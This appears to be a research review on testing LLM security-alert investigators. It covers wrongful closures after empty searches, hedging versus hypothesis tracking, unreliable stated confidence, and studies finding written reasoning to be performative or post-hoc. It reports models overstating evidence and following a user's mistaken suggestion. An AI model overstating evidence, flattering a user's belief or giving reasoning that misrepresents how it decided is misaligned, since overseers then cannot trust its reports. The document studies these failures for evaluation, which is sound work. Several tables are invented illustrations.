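A coder has to rely on what the agent wrote to tell whether it misread a record or noted the record and overrode it. If the agent never mentions the record, the coder can't tell which happened and should say so. Even an explicit remark about the record may not have influenced the verdict.

### What the ALERT-BENCH traces show

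Tsegai and colleagues checked all 6,235 investigations from their comparison of five agent designs to see whether any search had returned a record before the agent gave its verdict. One of the designs, ReAct, reads each result before choosing its next search and can make up to five searches. Self-Refine reviews its own verdict, and Direct-Prompt, a simple design, makes at most three searches.

| Design | Attack alerts closed when no search returned a record | Attack alerts closed when at least one did |
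|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 98.6% | 30.3% |
| Self-Refine | 96.2% | 37.6% |
| Direct-Prompt | 80.0% | 27.6% |

The two remaining designs also closed at least 88% of attack alerts when they had found nothing. Closing became more likely with each empty search. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches were empty, and 11.9% after two empty searches.

But empty searches explain only part of the problem. Of the 602 wrongful closures across the five designs, 211 followed an investigation that retrieved no records, and the other 391 (65%) followed at least one successful search. A rough calculation from the published rates suggests that if the agents had closed attack alerts after empty searches only as often as after successful ones, there would have been about 90 to 120 fewer wrongful closures, leaving around 500.

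We can't tell from the traces which route those 391 closures took, because ALERT-BENCH doesn't mark a sufficiency point. A search can also return a record without telling the agent anything new. In a later test of the researchers' own system, AIDA, the only missed attack followed a search for a web address that appeared once in the logs, so the search returned only the original alert. A count of successful searches would still include it.

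As a control, Tsegai and colleagues made the same comparison for benign alerts. The closing rate differed by at most 2.8 percentage points between investigations that found records and those that found none. They conclude that retrieval has little effect when closing is the right decision. The control is weaker than it looks, because the designs closed nearly all benign alerts anyway. An agent that closes 99% of them after finding records can close at most one percentage point more after finding none.

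A better check is how often closures after empty searches were right. The agents closed 937 benign alerts and 211 attack alerts without retrieving any records, so 18.4% of these closures were wrong. Attacks made up 18.0% of the sample, so closing an alert after empty searches was no safer than closing one at random.

Four of the five designs also made fewer successful searches before closing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct averaged 0.92 before closing and 1.24 before escalating, and the design that checks its own verdict averaged 1.68 and 2.55. Direct-Prompt showed no difference. Ideally, closing an alert would take more searching than escalating one, since nobody may look at a closed alert again. But most of the closed alerts were benign and most of the escalated ones were attacks, so part of the difference may come from the alerts themselves. For example, a mail login may have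 fewer related records than a web scan.

The link between empty searches and closing is also only a correlation. Some attacks may leave few traces, making them harder both to search for and to recognise. An agent that already thinks an alert is harmless may also write a careless query. The logs themselves were probably not the main obstacle, because AIDA got an empty result in only 10 of the 225 attack investigations, while each of the five designs, using the same search tools, got one in 97 to 208. ReAct and Direct-Prompt also judged similarly once they had records, escalating 79 and 85 respectively of the 120 attack alerts where both had retrieved something. These findings are consistent with empty results pushing agents towards closing, but establishing that would take an experiment that controls what the searches return.

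### When does finding nothing mean that nothing happened?

An empty search is evidence that something didn't happen only if the search would have found it. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions: the source must be complete for what it covers, and it must cover everything the question is about. A complete approval list for all servers can justify concluding that nobody approved work on the payroll server tonight. The first 20 results of a keyword search can't, and neither can a complete list for another office.

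The researchers generated 2,500 pairs of test questions. Both versions in a pair have the same question and the same facts, which never mention the thing asked about. The source covers the whole question in one version, so the right answer is "no", but not in the other, where the right answer is "unknown". The terms over-closure and under-closure refer to closing a question, not an alert. Over-closure means answering "no" when the answer is unknown, and under-closure means answering "unknown" when the source justifies a "no".

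| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B: over / under | Claude Haiku 4.5: over / under | Gemma-4-12B: over / under |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 37% / 22% | 41% / 12% | 76% / 1% |
| States the rule | 27% / 13% | 13% / 20% | 45% / 5% |
| States the rule, asks for step-by-step reasoning | 28% / 4% | 12% / 8% | 25% / 5% |
| States the rule, makes "unknown" the default | 13% / 31% | 12% / 22% | 31% / 7% |

Without guidance, all three models were more likely to over-close than to under-close. Stating the rule helped overall, but some prompts mostly reduced one error while increasing the other. Making "unknown" the default halved Qwen's over-closure and more than doubled its under-closure.

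The models did worst when only the type of source indicated how much it covered. They recognised 82% to 100% of the complete sources in the four main prompt conditions, but at most 28% of the partial ones. This suggests that models may also misread SIEM searches, which often return an empty list without warning that a server had stopped sending logs. All three models are fairly small, though, and a larger one might do better.

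Telling a model which sources are complete doesn't always solve the problem. In *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026), the prompt states whether missing information counts as false or as unknown. When the prompt declared only certain kinds of fact complete, five of the six models often answered "unknown" about those facts too, and were right in only 5% to 62% of such cases. In a variant with one complete and one partial source, DeepSeek V4 Flash treated absence from the partial source as proof 30% of the time. Mistral Medium 3.5 never did that, but it failed to draw the justified conclusion from the complete source in 29% of cases. A prompt that corrects one of these two models could easily make the other worse.

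Wrongly concluding that something didn't happen can make an agent more likely to close an alert or to escalate it, depending on what it was looking for. The agent is more likely to close the alert if it wrongly concludes that nobody logged in from an unfamiliar place, and more likely to escalate if it wrongly concludes that nobody approved the work.

Bayes' rule shows how much an empty search should count. Take the backup alert, with odds of attack of 1 to 11, and a search for an earlier login from an unfamiliar place. Suppose the search comes back empty in 98% of harmless cases. If it covers all the relevant logs and would find the login in 90% of attacks, an empty result has a likelihood ratio of 0.10 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.1, and lowers the odds to roughly 1 to 108. If it covers only one hour and would find the login in 20% of attacks, the agent sees the same empty list, but the ratio is 0.80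 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.82, and the odds fall only to about 1 to 13.

An agent can partly check an empty search result by running a similar search for something it knows is there, such as the event behind the alert. If that search is also empty, the query or the log source is faulty. If it finds the event, the agent still has to check that the logs cover the right machines and hours.

### Replaying a case up to the sufficiency point

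Finding that an agent stopped early doesn't show that stopping early caused its error, because it might have misjudged the full evidence too. To test this, Feng and colleagues took cases in which a model had answered too soon and gave the same model all the findings up to the sufficiency point, in a fresh conversation without its earlier answer. They then measured which diagnosis it considered most likely. The models now ranked the correct diagnosis first in 49.2% to 78.4% of the cases they had originally got wrong, depending on the model. In the remaining cases, seeing the evidence they had missed did not correct the error.

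The researchers also reran the prematurely answered cases, blocking any answer before the sufficiency point and then letting the model answer or keep waiting. Between 33% and 51% of these cases changed from a failure to a correct diagnosis, and 2% to 6% changed the other way, in some cases perhaps because the model then never answered. The block shows how much stopping early affects diagnoses, but a hospital couldn't use it as a remedy because it requires knowing where the sufficiency point is.

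A security version of the replay could work as follows:

1. Collect the wrongful closures in which the agent never retrieved the decisive record.
2. Cut each transcript just before the verdict.
3. Add the missing search and its real result, in the format the tool normally uses.
4. Ask the same model for a verdict.
5. Repeat with nothing added, and again with an irrelevant entry from the same source, such as an approval for another server.

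Suppose there are 100 such closures. The model escalates 8 when nothing is added, 15 after the irrelevant entry and 70 after the decisive one. The content of the decisive entry accounts for about 55 of the changes (70 minus 15), and the 30 alerts that stay closed after it suggest a problem with judgment. The tester should also replay the matched benign cases, because a model that escalates after seeing any approval entry would otherwise appear to have been corrected by the decisive one.

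Feng and colleagues removed the earlier answer, so their result shows that the models could identify the right diagnosis but doesn't show that they would change one they had already given. Running the security replay once with the agent's earlier reasoning and once without it would show how much that reasoning keeps the agent from changing its first explanation.

Blocking early closures may achieve less in a SOC than in the medical test. A medical model that waited received the next finding automatically, while an agent that can't close yet still has to choose to query the approval list. A tester can run a second version of the test that only blocks the closure and lets the agent keep searching. If the agent escalates when it is given the record but not when it only has more time, it can use the evidence but fails to look for it.

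### Coding early fixation

Some researchers look for premature conclusions in the reasoning itself. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) studied six open models diagnosing faults in cloud software. The researchers read 170 outputs over several rounds and listed 16 reasoning failures. GPT-5 then used this list to label 3,073 traces. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of the labelled traces and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement, but 30 traces can contain only a few examples of the rarer failures.

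They label a trace as anchoring bias when the model fixes on one hypothesis too early and neglects to explore alternatives. One related label covers keeping a claim after later evidence has contradicted it, and another covers relying on evidence too weak for the diagnosis. Anchoring was among the clearest signs of a wrong answer. Accuracy was at least 15 percentage points lower in traces with that label, and also in traces where the model failed to update.

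By contrast, traces labeled as having weak evidence were correct slightly more often. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to their scoring. Each model had to offer three hypotheses, so a trace could receive the label for a poorly supported third guess and still count as correct for the first. A model investigator avoids this problem because it gives one verdict per alert.

Under the anchoring rule, the judge decides what counts as "too early", and a judge who knows that the verdict was wrong may be quicker to see fixation. The sufficiency point provides a firmer standard. A coder could record early fixation when the agent adopts an explanation before that point, runs no later search that could support a rival explanation, and closes the alert based on the first one. Coders can apply this rule without knowing whether the alert was an attack, so they can also use it to find fixation in harmless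 cases, where it would otherwise go unnoticed because the verdict is right.

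## How can hypothesis tracking be told from hedging?

Suppose two model investigators handle the harmless version of the payroll case. Both close the alert, and their reports match. Each writes that the export is probably the planned storage move, although a stolen administrator account or a faulty job could also explain it.

One investigator searched the approval list because a thief would probably have no approval for that night. It found one and closed the alert. If the list had shown approval only for Saturday, it would have escalated. The other investigator read the ticket, looked up the ticket number again, and added the alternative explanations while writing its report. It would have closed the alert whatever the list contained.

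The investigator that checked the list was tracking hypotheses, which means keeping rival explanations open so that new evidence changes the searches and the verdict. The other was hedging, which means using cautious wording that doesn't affect the searches or the verdict. Both were right this time, and a reviewer who read only the reports couldn't tell which would miss an attack. They differ in how they would respond to different evidence, so a tester has to change the evidence and run them again.

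### Counting alternatives

Counting hedges or listed hypotheses can't distinguish these investigators, because their reports contain the same hedges and hypotheses. The counts are also easy to raise, since a model prompted for three explanations will give three even if it has already reached a conclusion.

Grading the reasoning has a similar weakness. Braitsch and colleagues graded models' reasoning about blood cancer cases on a ten-point scale, which gave good marks even when the models had barely investigated. Up to two of the ten points were for considering alternatives, and the models earned 77.5% of those points. Between the first and last rounds, the average number of requests for information fell from 7.5 to 1.8, yet most models' total scores rose slightly and their reasoning grew longer. Models with higher scores did tend to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.56 across 17 models).

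A model can also mention a valid consideration in cases where it doesn't apply. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, asked models questions such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. The sensible answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Each question had a matched version without the unstated requirement. Across ten models, four kinds of reasoning prompt raised average accuracy on the original questions by only 1 to 4 percentage points. On the matched versions, accuracy fell by about 40 points or more, because the models applied the requirement to questions that didn't have it.

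A SOC could get the same result by telling its investigator to always consider stolen credentials. The investigator might then mention theft in every report and escalate harmless maintenance along with the attacks. Its reports would look thoughtful, and only the matched benign cases would reveal the problem.

### What stated confidence measures

Many investigators also give a numerical confidence. Canale's fine-tuned triage models output a confidence of 0.9 with every answer, because every training example contained that figure. The policy let them close an alert only at a confidence of 0.9 or more, so the confidence threshold never stopped a closure. Canale suggests calculating confidence from the probability that the model assigns to its verdict and calibrating it on separate alerts, but did not test this.

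That constant came from the training data, but small models can come close to it without such training. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes earlier tests in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. The models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text, were more informative than their stated confidence, since simple classifiers trained on them could partly separate right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.6 to 0.8).

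Larger models vary their stated confidence more, but that confidence may not measure what a SOC assumes it does. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and rate their confidence. Kumaran told them only afterwards that they could withhold an answer, and they then chose whether to show it to a user or abstain. Kumaran compared how well the confidence rating predicted this choice with how well it predicted whether the answer was right.

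In four models that answered without a reasoning stage, confidence stated in words predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13 in AUC. The median gap was 0.02 for calibrated token probabilities, which are derived from the probability the model gave its chosen answer. Stated confidence showed the same pattern in four models that reasoned before answering. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects how ready a model is to stand by its answer.

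An investigator's stated confidence predicts its behaviour. But an investigator that believes a false ticket will state high confidence because it is ready to stand by its decision to close the investigation.

Other work also separates a model's stated confidence from the process that produced its answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) finds that stated confidence comes mainly from an evaluation after the answer and does not simply report the probabilities that generated it. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 30 models on 10 tasks and describes stated confidence as a lossy version of the internal signal. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), whether stated confidence or token probabilities look better can depend on how researchers compare them, even for the same answers.

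Researchers also disagree about how far confidence guides decisions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) finds that internal confidence helps determine whether a model abstains. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) finds that models whose stated confidence is informative often keep answering even when the penalty for a mistake is so high that they should abstain. Both findings can be true if confidence affects which answers a model withholds first, but the penalty for a mistake has little effect on how many it withholds.

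So if a SOC tells an investigator that a missed attack is as bad as 80 false escalations, the investigator may still close the same cases. If the investigator's probabilities are reliable, the SOC can apply the threshold itself.

Comparing an investigator's stated confidence across different sets of records can show whether it is tracking hypotheses, which a single figure can't. If the investigator states 0.9 with the approval and still states 0.9 when the list shows only Saturday, the approval had no effect on its stated confidence.

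### Does the written reasoning show how the model decided?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not show whether alternative hypotheses affected the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews tests of written reasoning, including some in which researchers put a hint in the prompt and models often followed it without mentioning it. It also cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer.

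An investigator has to search the approval list to know what it contains, so its search log is reliable evidence of whether it checked. Comparing a ticket with an approval is a shorter step, and a model may be able to do it without writing anything down. The written comparison could therefore be a justification added after the model had already decided.

Two studies find that models often settle on an answer before their written reasoning shows it. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) uses classifiers on a model's activations to predict its final answer, and finds that they can do so early, while the text still reads as undecided. How often this happens depends on the difficulty of the question. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) finds a similar mismatch across nine open-weight models and seven benchmarks, most commonly reasoning that continued after the model had settled on an answer.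 It concludes that written reasoning can improve accuracy but is an imperfect means of oversight.

The method in *Drop the Act* (2026) doesn't require access to activations. It cuts off the reasoning at each step, tells the model to stop and answer, and records the first step at which the answer is correct. This shows only whether the model kept writing after it could already give the answer, not whether the written steps support the answer or caused it.

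A tester can adapt this to alerts by copying the transcript after each search and asking the model for an immediate verdict from that copy. The tester should compare these early verdicts with the investigator's own final verdict, not the correct one, because the aim is to study wrongful closures. In the payroll attack, a hedging investigator's early verdicts might be "benign" after it reads the ticket and again after it reads Saturday's approval, even while its text continues to discuss a stolen account. A tracking investigator's early verdicts would switch to "escalate" once it had read the approval list.

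A verdict that never changes is a warning sign only if the investigator has read something that should have changed it. In the harmless version, "benign" after every search could be reasonable. The instruction to answer at once may also produce a verdict the investigator wouldn't have reached otherwise.

*Position* (2026) describes another approach, in which the tester changes the factor that the model's explanation gives as decisive and checks whether the model's behaviour changes too. If an investigator writes that it closed an alert because of an approval, removing the approval should stop it from closing the alert.

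### The Nautil study

*Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) contains the most complete test of this kind. Its dataset, Nautil, has 731 investigations: 140 from transport and chemical-safety boards, 142 of aviation accidents, 130 of vehicle defects, and 319 of server incidents at an internet company.

The investigator receives a question about the cause, a short brief, a few opening records and a list of neutral titles for the remaining records. It can request up to 12 records at a time over at most 15 turns. It then either closes the case and states the cause, or leaves it open and names what is missing. Closing a case means concluding that the evidence establishes a cause, which is different from calling an alert benign. Leaving a case open is the nearest equivalent to escalating it. The right decision depends on whether the official investigation determined the cause.

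In one case, a small aircraft failed to climb and hit trees. A later test found a weak cylinder, but no one oversaw the test and the maintenance records were missing. The official finding was a partial loss of engine power for undetermined reasons. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote that the precise mechanical reason could not be determined and then closed the case, while a much smaller model that the researchers had trained left it open.

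Accuracy alone was a poor measure because the source of a case largely predicted the answer. The main test set has 64 cases with official reports, of which 23 should close. The boards usually determine a cause, while the aviation and vehicle reports in the set usually don't. A rule that closes every board case and leaves all others open is right on 18 of the 23 cases that should close and 36 of the 41 that shouldn't. This rule uses no evidence from the cases, but its balanced accuracy is 83.0%, compared with 79.3% for Gemini.

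This is the same problem as in ALERT-BENCH, where the name of the detection rule alone identified nearly every attack alert. Bi and colleagues therefore also calculated balanced accuracy within each source, where the guessing rule scores 50%. Gemini scored 77.0%, although two of the three sources each had only two or three cases that should have been closed.

An answer overstates the evidence if it presents something as established when the evidence only suggests it. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol as the judge, Gemini named the right cause in 84% of cases but overstated the evidence in 91%. It also closed 17 of the 41 cases that the official reports had left undetermined.

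The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 545 example investigations written by GPT-6 Sol. The model's rate of overstatement fell from 97% to 35%, but its rate of naming the right cause barely changed, going from 54% to 56%.

To measure evidence dependence, Bi and colleagues made two reduced versions of each case that GPT-6 Sol had closed. One lacked the records that supported the conclusion, and the other, a control, lacked the same number of other records. Evidence dependence is the difference in closing rate between the two versions. Both have the same source, question and number of records, so neither guessing from the source nor a general reluctance to close cases with few records should produce a difference.

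One case concerned side air bags that could fail because of faulty connectors. The fine-tuned model closed the case when the researchers removed two unrelated records, but left it open when they removed the record of a repair campaign and the crash tests, because the remaining warranty claims showed only a possible component problem. The untrained model closed the case on the warranty claims alone.

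The table gives the results for the 23 cases with official reports. The figures for discussing alternatives come from all 64 cases.

| Investigator | Discusses alternatives (judge: GPT-6 Sol) | Discusses alternatives (judge: Claude Sonnet 5) | Closed, other records removed | Closed, grounds removed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 19% | 27% | 93% | 87% | −6 |
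| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 53% | 77% | 100% | 93% | −7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned | 38% | 30% | 52% | 26% | −26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 17% | 14% | 77% | 61% | −16 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Not judged | 78% | 83% | 35% | −48 |

Gemini discussed alternatives more often than the fine-tuned model, but its decision to close depended much less on the evidence. Sonnet 5 found that GPT-6 Sol discussed alternatives about as often as Gemini, yet GPT-6 Sol's closing rate fell by 48 points when records were removed, while Gemini's fell by seven. A model that discusses alternatives can evidently be either tracking hypotheses or hedging. However, GPT-6 Sol had an advantage because the removed records were the ones it had cited when it wrote the example investigations.

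The sample is small. The 95% confidence interval for the change is −44 to −9 points for the fine-tuned model and −17 to 0 for Gemini. The interval for the difference between the two models just includes zero.

Gemini may also have closed some cases on other evidence that was good enough. Bi and colleagues checked for this by looking for removed records whose content appeared elsewhere in the file. They found none in 20 cases, including some server incidents. In those cases, Gemini closed 7 points more often without the grounds than in the control, and the fine-tuned model closed 23 points less often. The interval for that difference excludes zero.

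The fine-tuned model closed only 45% of the cases it should have closed, so a SOC with a similar investigator would have many open cases left to review. When it left a case open, it named specific missing evidence only 32% of the time, while Gemini did so every time. An analyst would find Gemini's list of gaps more useful, but only when Gemini left the case open.

The training examples included a hypothesis ledger, which marked each hypothesis as open, favoured or weakened and cited evidence for every change. When the researchers trained the model without the ledger, removing the grounds lowered its closing rate by 9 points, compared with 26 points with the ledger. Its balanced accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.3%, a difference within the noise, so a tester who looked only at accuracy might have discarded the ledger. The loss of evidence dependence is clear when the 39 server cases are included,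 but on the 23 cases alone its interval reaches zero.

Asking the untrained model to keep the same kind of ledger helped much less. The model still left only 18% of the undetermined cases open and overstated the evidence in 95% of its answers. It discussed alternatives in 16% of answers, slightly less often than without the ledger. Bi and colleagues don't report the removal test for this version, so how much it depends on the evidence is unknown. Filling in a ledger seems to matter less than learning from examples in which the entries change with the evidence.

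The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct decisions to close a case or leave it open. Balanced accuracy rose to 83.3%, though they had chosen this version partly using cases from the test set. Evidence dependence fell from 26 points to 16, and the model discussed alternatives less than half as often. Adding a judge's score for answer quality to every reward was worse, because the model then closed only 17% of the cases it should have closed.

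### Judging hedged text

The removal test doesn't need a judge because the investigator's decision is explicit. Grading overstatement and discussion of alternatives does, and the judges disagreed. When three models graded the same 50 answers, GPT-6 Sol found overstatement in 70%, Grok 4.7 in 72% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28%. GPT-6 Sol and Sonnet 5 agreed about overstatement on only half of the answers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.15). Pairs of judges agreed 74% to 80% of the time on whether an answer discussed alternatives (kappas of 0.38 to 0.49).

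All three judges found much less overstatement in the trained models than in the untrained ones. We can therefore use their grades to compare investigators, but a figure such as "this investigator overstates in 35% of its reports" means little unless the reader knows which judge graded them.

Judges may also react to a report's style. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) gave models pairs of job interview answers with equivalent content, one hedged and one confident. The models scored the hedged answers lower and more often recommended rejecting those candidates. If security judges share this preference, they could penalise an investigator for accurately reporting that the evidence is incomplete.

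A clear rule for what counts as a verdict helps. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) told their judge to count a leading answer as the model's choice even if it came with doubts, and to grade a refusal to choose separately. By that rule, "probably maintenance, although credential theft remains possible" is a benign verdict. In a SOC, whether an alert with that comment is closed or left open determines whether it counts as a verdict.

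For the remaining judgments, a tester can check the judge by giving it the same report twice, once with the hedges deleted. The deletion should change the overstatement score if the hedges had made a claim more accurate, but it should not change the score for considering alternatives if the deleted words were only "perhaps" and "possibly".

### Changing the evidence in a security case

A tester can run the same test on the payroll case. The tester starts with the harmless version, where the approval list has an entry for tonight, and runs each investigator on four sets of records. These closing rates are invented.

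| Records | Tracks hypotheses | Hedges | Escalates nearly everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless case, all records | 90% | 92% | 6% |
| Harmless case, unrelated source unavailable | 88% | 91% | 5% |
| Harmless case, approval list unavailable | 30% | 88% | 4% |
| Attack, approval list shows only Saturday | 8% | 85% | 2% |

Evidence dependence is the difference between the second and third rows. It is 58 points for the tracking investigator, 3 for the hedging one and 1 for the one that escalates nearly everything. The last two score similarly even though the hedging investigator misses most attacks and the other overwhelms the analysts, so evidence dependence is useful only alongside the closing rates.

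How the tester removes the approval matters. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) gives a formal rule for removing evidence when diagnosing failures. Removing records may change a settled verdict to "unknown" but must never reverse it, and removing irrelevant records must change nothing. The rule assumes that a missing record is never evidence that something didn't happen.

That assumption fails if the tester deletes only tonight's entry from a complete approval list, because the missing entry would be evidence against the innocent explanation. To remove evidence without adding any, the tester should have the tool return an error instead of the list. The control should return the same kind of error for an unrelated source, in case errors alone make an investigator cautious.

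Escalating is the right response to the missing list only if the ticket alone doesn't justify closing. Whether it does depends on how harmful the SOC considers a missed attack. If the SOC considers the harm small, an investigator that kept closing would be following the SOC's own threshold.

**Inserting a contradiction.** The fourth row replaces tonight's approval with Saturday's, which turns the case into the attack version. This tests whether the investigator changes its verdict when the evidence points to an attack, which requires more than noticing missing evidence. An investigator that escalates when a tool fails might still explain away an approval for the wrong night.

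One test is to change the order in which an investigator finds the ticket and the approval list. Once it has read both, the order shouldn't affect its verdict. If the hedging investigator closes 85% of the attacks when it finds the ticket first and 60% when it finds the approval list first, some of its closures depend on which explanation it saw first.

Xiao and Yu found large effects of this kind in search agents. They kept the same three documents on the first page of search results and swapped only the positions of the ones supporting the right and wrong answers. When the document supporting the wrong answer came first, nine of ten models adopted that answer measurably more often, by 8 to 66 percentage points. When the prompt supplied all the evidence in full, only one model showed a detectable effect. The agents could make only three tool calls, so the order probably influenced what they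 read as well as how they weighed it.

The same study shows why a tester should record each stage of a search. Xiao and Yu told the models that the user believed a wrong answer but wasn't sure and wanted it checked. Accuracy fell by 15 to 44 points in six of the nine models they could compare. GPT-5.6 Luna retrieved much less of the evidence against the suggestion. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened that evidence, but in 45% of those runs it still gave a wrong answer that included the suggested name. When told to look for contrary evidence, MiniMax opened it more often, but its accuracy fell by a further 10.5 points. So the number of searches for contrary evidence isn't a reliable measure of hypothesis tracking either.

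A tester can stop the investigator after it has read the ticket and score which source it chooses to search next. Suppose it can query 12 sources, and three of them contain evidence that distinguishes between the hypotheses. A random choice would find one of the three 25% of the time. If an investigator that tracks hypotheses chooses one of the three in 70% of runs and a hedging investigator does so in 28%, the hedging investigator is doing little better than chance.

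*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) used this comparison in simulated biology. Seven models experimented on artificial organisms with 20 genes to find a hidden fault. The researchers controlled the simulation, so they could calculate which experiments would distinguish the true fault from other possible faults. The models chose such experiments 24.1% of the time, compared with 19.2% for random choice.

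Even so, the models ran at least one discriminating experiment before their diagnosis in 91% of the sessions where one could help. Only 30% of those sessions ended in the right diagnosis. To find out why, Gogleva and colleagues gave all seven models the same experimental records. When the researchers also listed the rival causes and the result to expect from each, the models identified the right cause 88% to 100% of the time. When the models had to work out the expected results themselves, their accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%.

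An investigator could fail in the same way by reading the approval list without first working out what a thief's entry would look like. The tester can check this by asking a copy of the investigator, before the search, what the list should contain if the work is genuine and what it should contain if the account is stolen. The question has to go to a copy because it could prompt the original to think of something it would otherwise have missed.

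An investigator could also score well on the next search out of habit. One with a fixed instruction to check the approval list would pass every payroll test without considering any hypothesis. The tester can detect this with a second case in which the cover story is a supplier's debugging session and the decisive record is in the supplier register. An investigator that tracks hypotheses will change its search to match the story. A SOC whose alerts nearly all involve planned maintenance might accept the fixed check, but an intruder who learned of it could choose a different story.

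### Agreement between repeated runs

In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) tested whether a model's internal activations show that an agent has settled on a course. They ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark where agents search for documents to answer questions. They recorded the activations at the fourth step of each run and measured how similar the activations were across the ten runs.

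The number of steps the agent took varied less for questions with more similar activations (a correlation of −0.35). The same association held in two other models and on a second benchmark. Three partial runs per question were enough to predict which questions would produce variable behaviour with an AUC of 0.81.

Much of this arises because runs that retrieve similar documents tend to have similar activations and to behave alike. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted stable behaviour better than the activations did (a correlation of −0.63), and once Mehta and Datta controlled for it, the activations added almost nothing. The association also disappeared on the harder half of the HotpotQA questions.

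The similarity measure could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Average similarity was 0.90 on the 62 questions that the agent nearly always answered correctly, and 0.93 on the 21 that it nearly always got wrong while mostly repeating the same answer. The difference was not statistically significant. The agent's behaviour varied 28% less when it was told to commit to a strategy than when it was given neutral text of the same length, but it was no more accurate.

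An investigator that finds the same false ticket in ten runs may close a real attack as benign all ten times. That agreement would show that the ticket reliably influences the investigator, not that the ticket is true. Disagreement between runs is more useful because a SOC can use it to identify alerts that need another search or a human reviewer.

Activations can also contain the relevant fact without the model using it. Li and colleagues trained classifiers to detect from activations whether a question's hidden requirement applied, and the classifiers were right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers then took activations from a prompt that stated the requirement outright and inserted them while the model processed the original question. This moved Qwen3-14B strongly towards the right answer but had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-20B. Detecting "stolen account"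 in an investigator's activations would therefore not establish whether that possibility could change its verdict.

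## How should a method be tested against wrongful closures?

Suppose a SOC tells its model investigator to weigh rival explanations, and the investigator then closes fewer attacks as benign. The instruction may have worked as intended. But the longer prompt may have changed the investigator's behaviour regardless of its content, or the investigator may have become less likely to close any alert, malicious or not, or it may have done more work on each alert. A trial needs a control for each of these three alternatives.

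### Four arms

Every arm investigates the same cases with the same model, tools and budget. Only the instructions differ:

1. The plain agent has its normal prompt.
2. The filler arm adds neutral text as long as the method's instructions.
3. The caution arm adds an instruction to escalate any alert the agent is unsure about, padded to the same length.
4. The method arm adds the alternative-explanation method.

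| Comparison | What a difference in wrongful closures would mean |
|---|---|
| Method and plain agent | Adopting the method changes the rate, for whatever reason |
| Filler and plain agent | Extra text changes the rate, whatever it says |
| Method and filler | The content of the instructions matters, not just their length |
| Method and caution | The method does something other than make the agent readier to escalate, if both arms escalate benign cases equally often |

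A SOC deciding whether to adopt the method mainly needs the first comparison. A researcher claiming that rival explanations caused the improvement needs the others too. The comparisons can give different results. Mehta and Datta's instruction to commit to a strategy made the agent's behaviour steadier than the filler text did, but not significantly steadier than the plain agent's after a correction for multiple comparisons. The agent's behaviour varied somewhat more with the filler text than without it, which made the instruction look better.

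None of these arms controls for hints. If the method's prompt includes an instruction to ask whether a thief would have approval for tonight, the agent learns which record decides the payroll case. That hint should be given to every arm or to none.

The test also needs to control for budget, because many alternative-explanation methods use several model calls. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared single agents with debates in which three agents exchanged answers over three rounds. Across 23 models, debate raised accuracy by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on three of four question sets. Compared with a majority vote over nine independent attempts by the same models, debate no longer had an advantage, and on one set it did worse by 2.3 points.

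A method that makes nine calls therefore needs controls that also make nine calls. The rule for combining their verdicts also matters, because escalating whenever any one of the nine runs escalates makes a system more cautious. Tsegai and colleagues gave their five designs the same alerts, model and tools, but allowed between three and fifteen searches per alert because they considered the budget part of each design. This is reasonable for comparing complete systems, but it can't show which part of a design made the difference.

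### Did the method catch more attacks?

An invented trial uses 100 attacks with planted benign evidence and 100 matched benign cases, built as in the two-by-two design described earlier. The plain agent escalates 60 of the attacks, and the agent using the method escalates 72. Both agents see the same attacks, so researchers can compare their results case by case.

| | Method escalates | Method closes |
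|---|---|---|
| Plain agent escalates | 54 | 6 |
| Plain agent closes | 18 | 22 |

McNemar's test compares paired yes-or-no results using only the cases where the two arms disagree. Here they disagree on 24 attacks. With the method, the agent escalated 18 that the plain agent had closed, and closed 6 that the plain agent had escalated. If the method made no difference, each of the 24 would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would then be about 2.3%, which is the exact p-value.

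The improvement from 60% to 72% is 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 21. Ignoring the pairing would give a p-value of about 0.07, because the analysis would treat the two percentages as results from unrelated sets of attacks. The researchers should also read the six newly closed cases, since they may share a weakness that an intruder could exploit.

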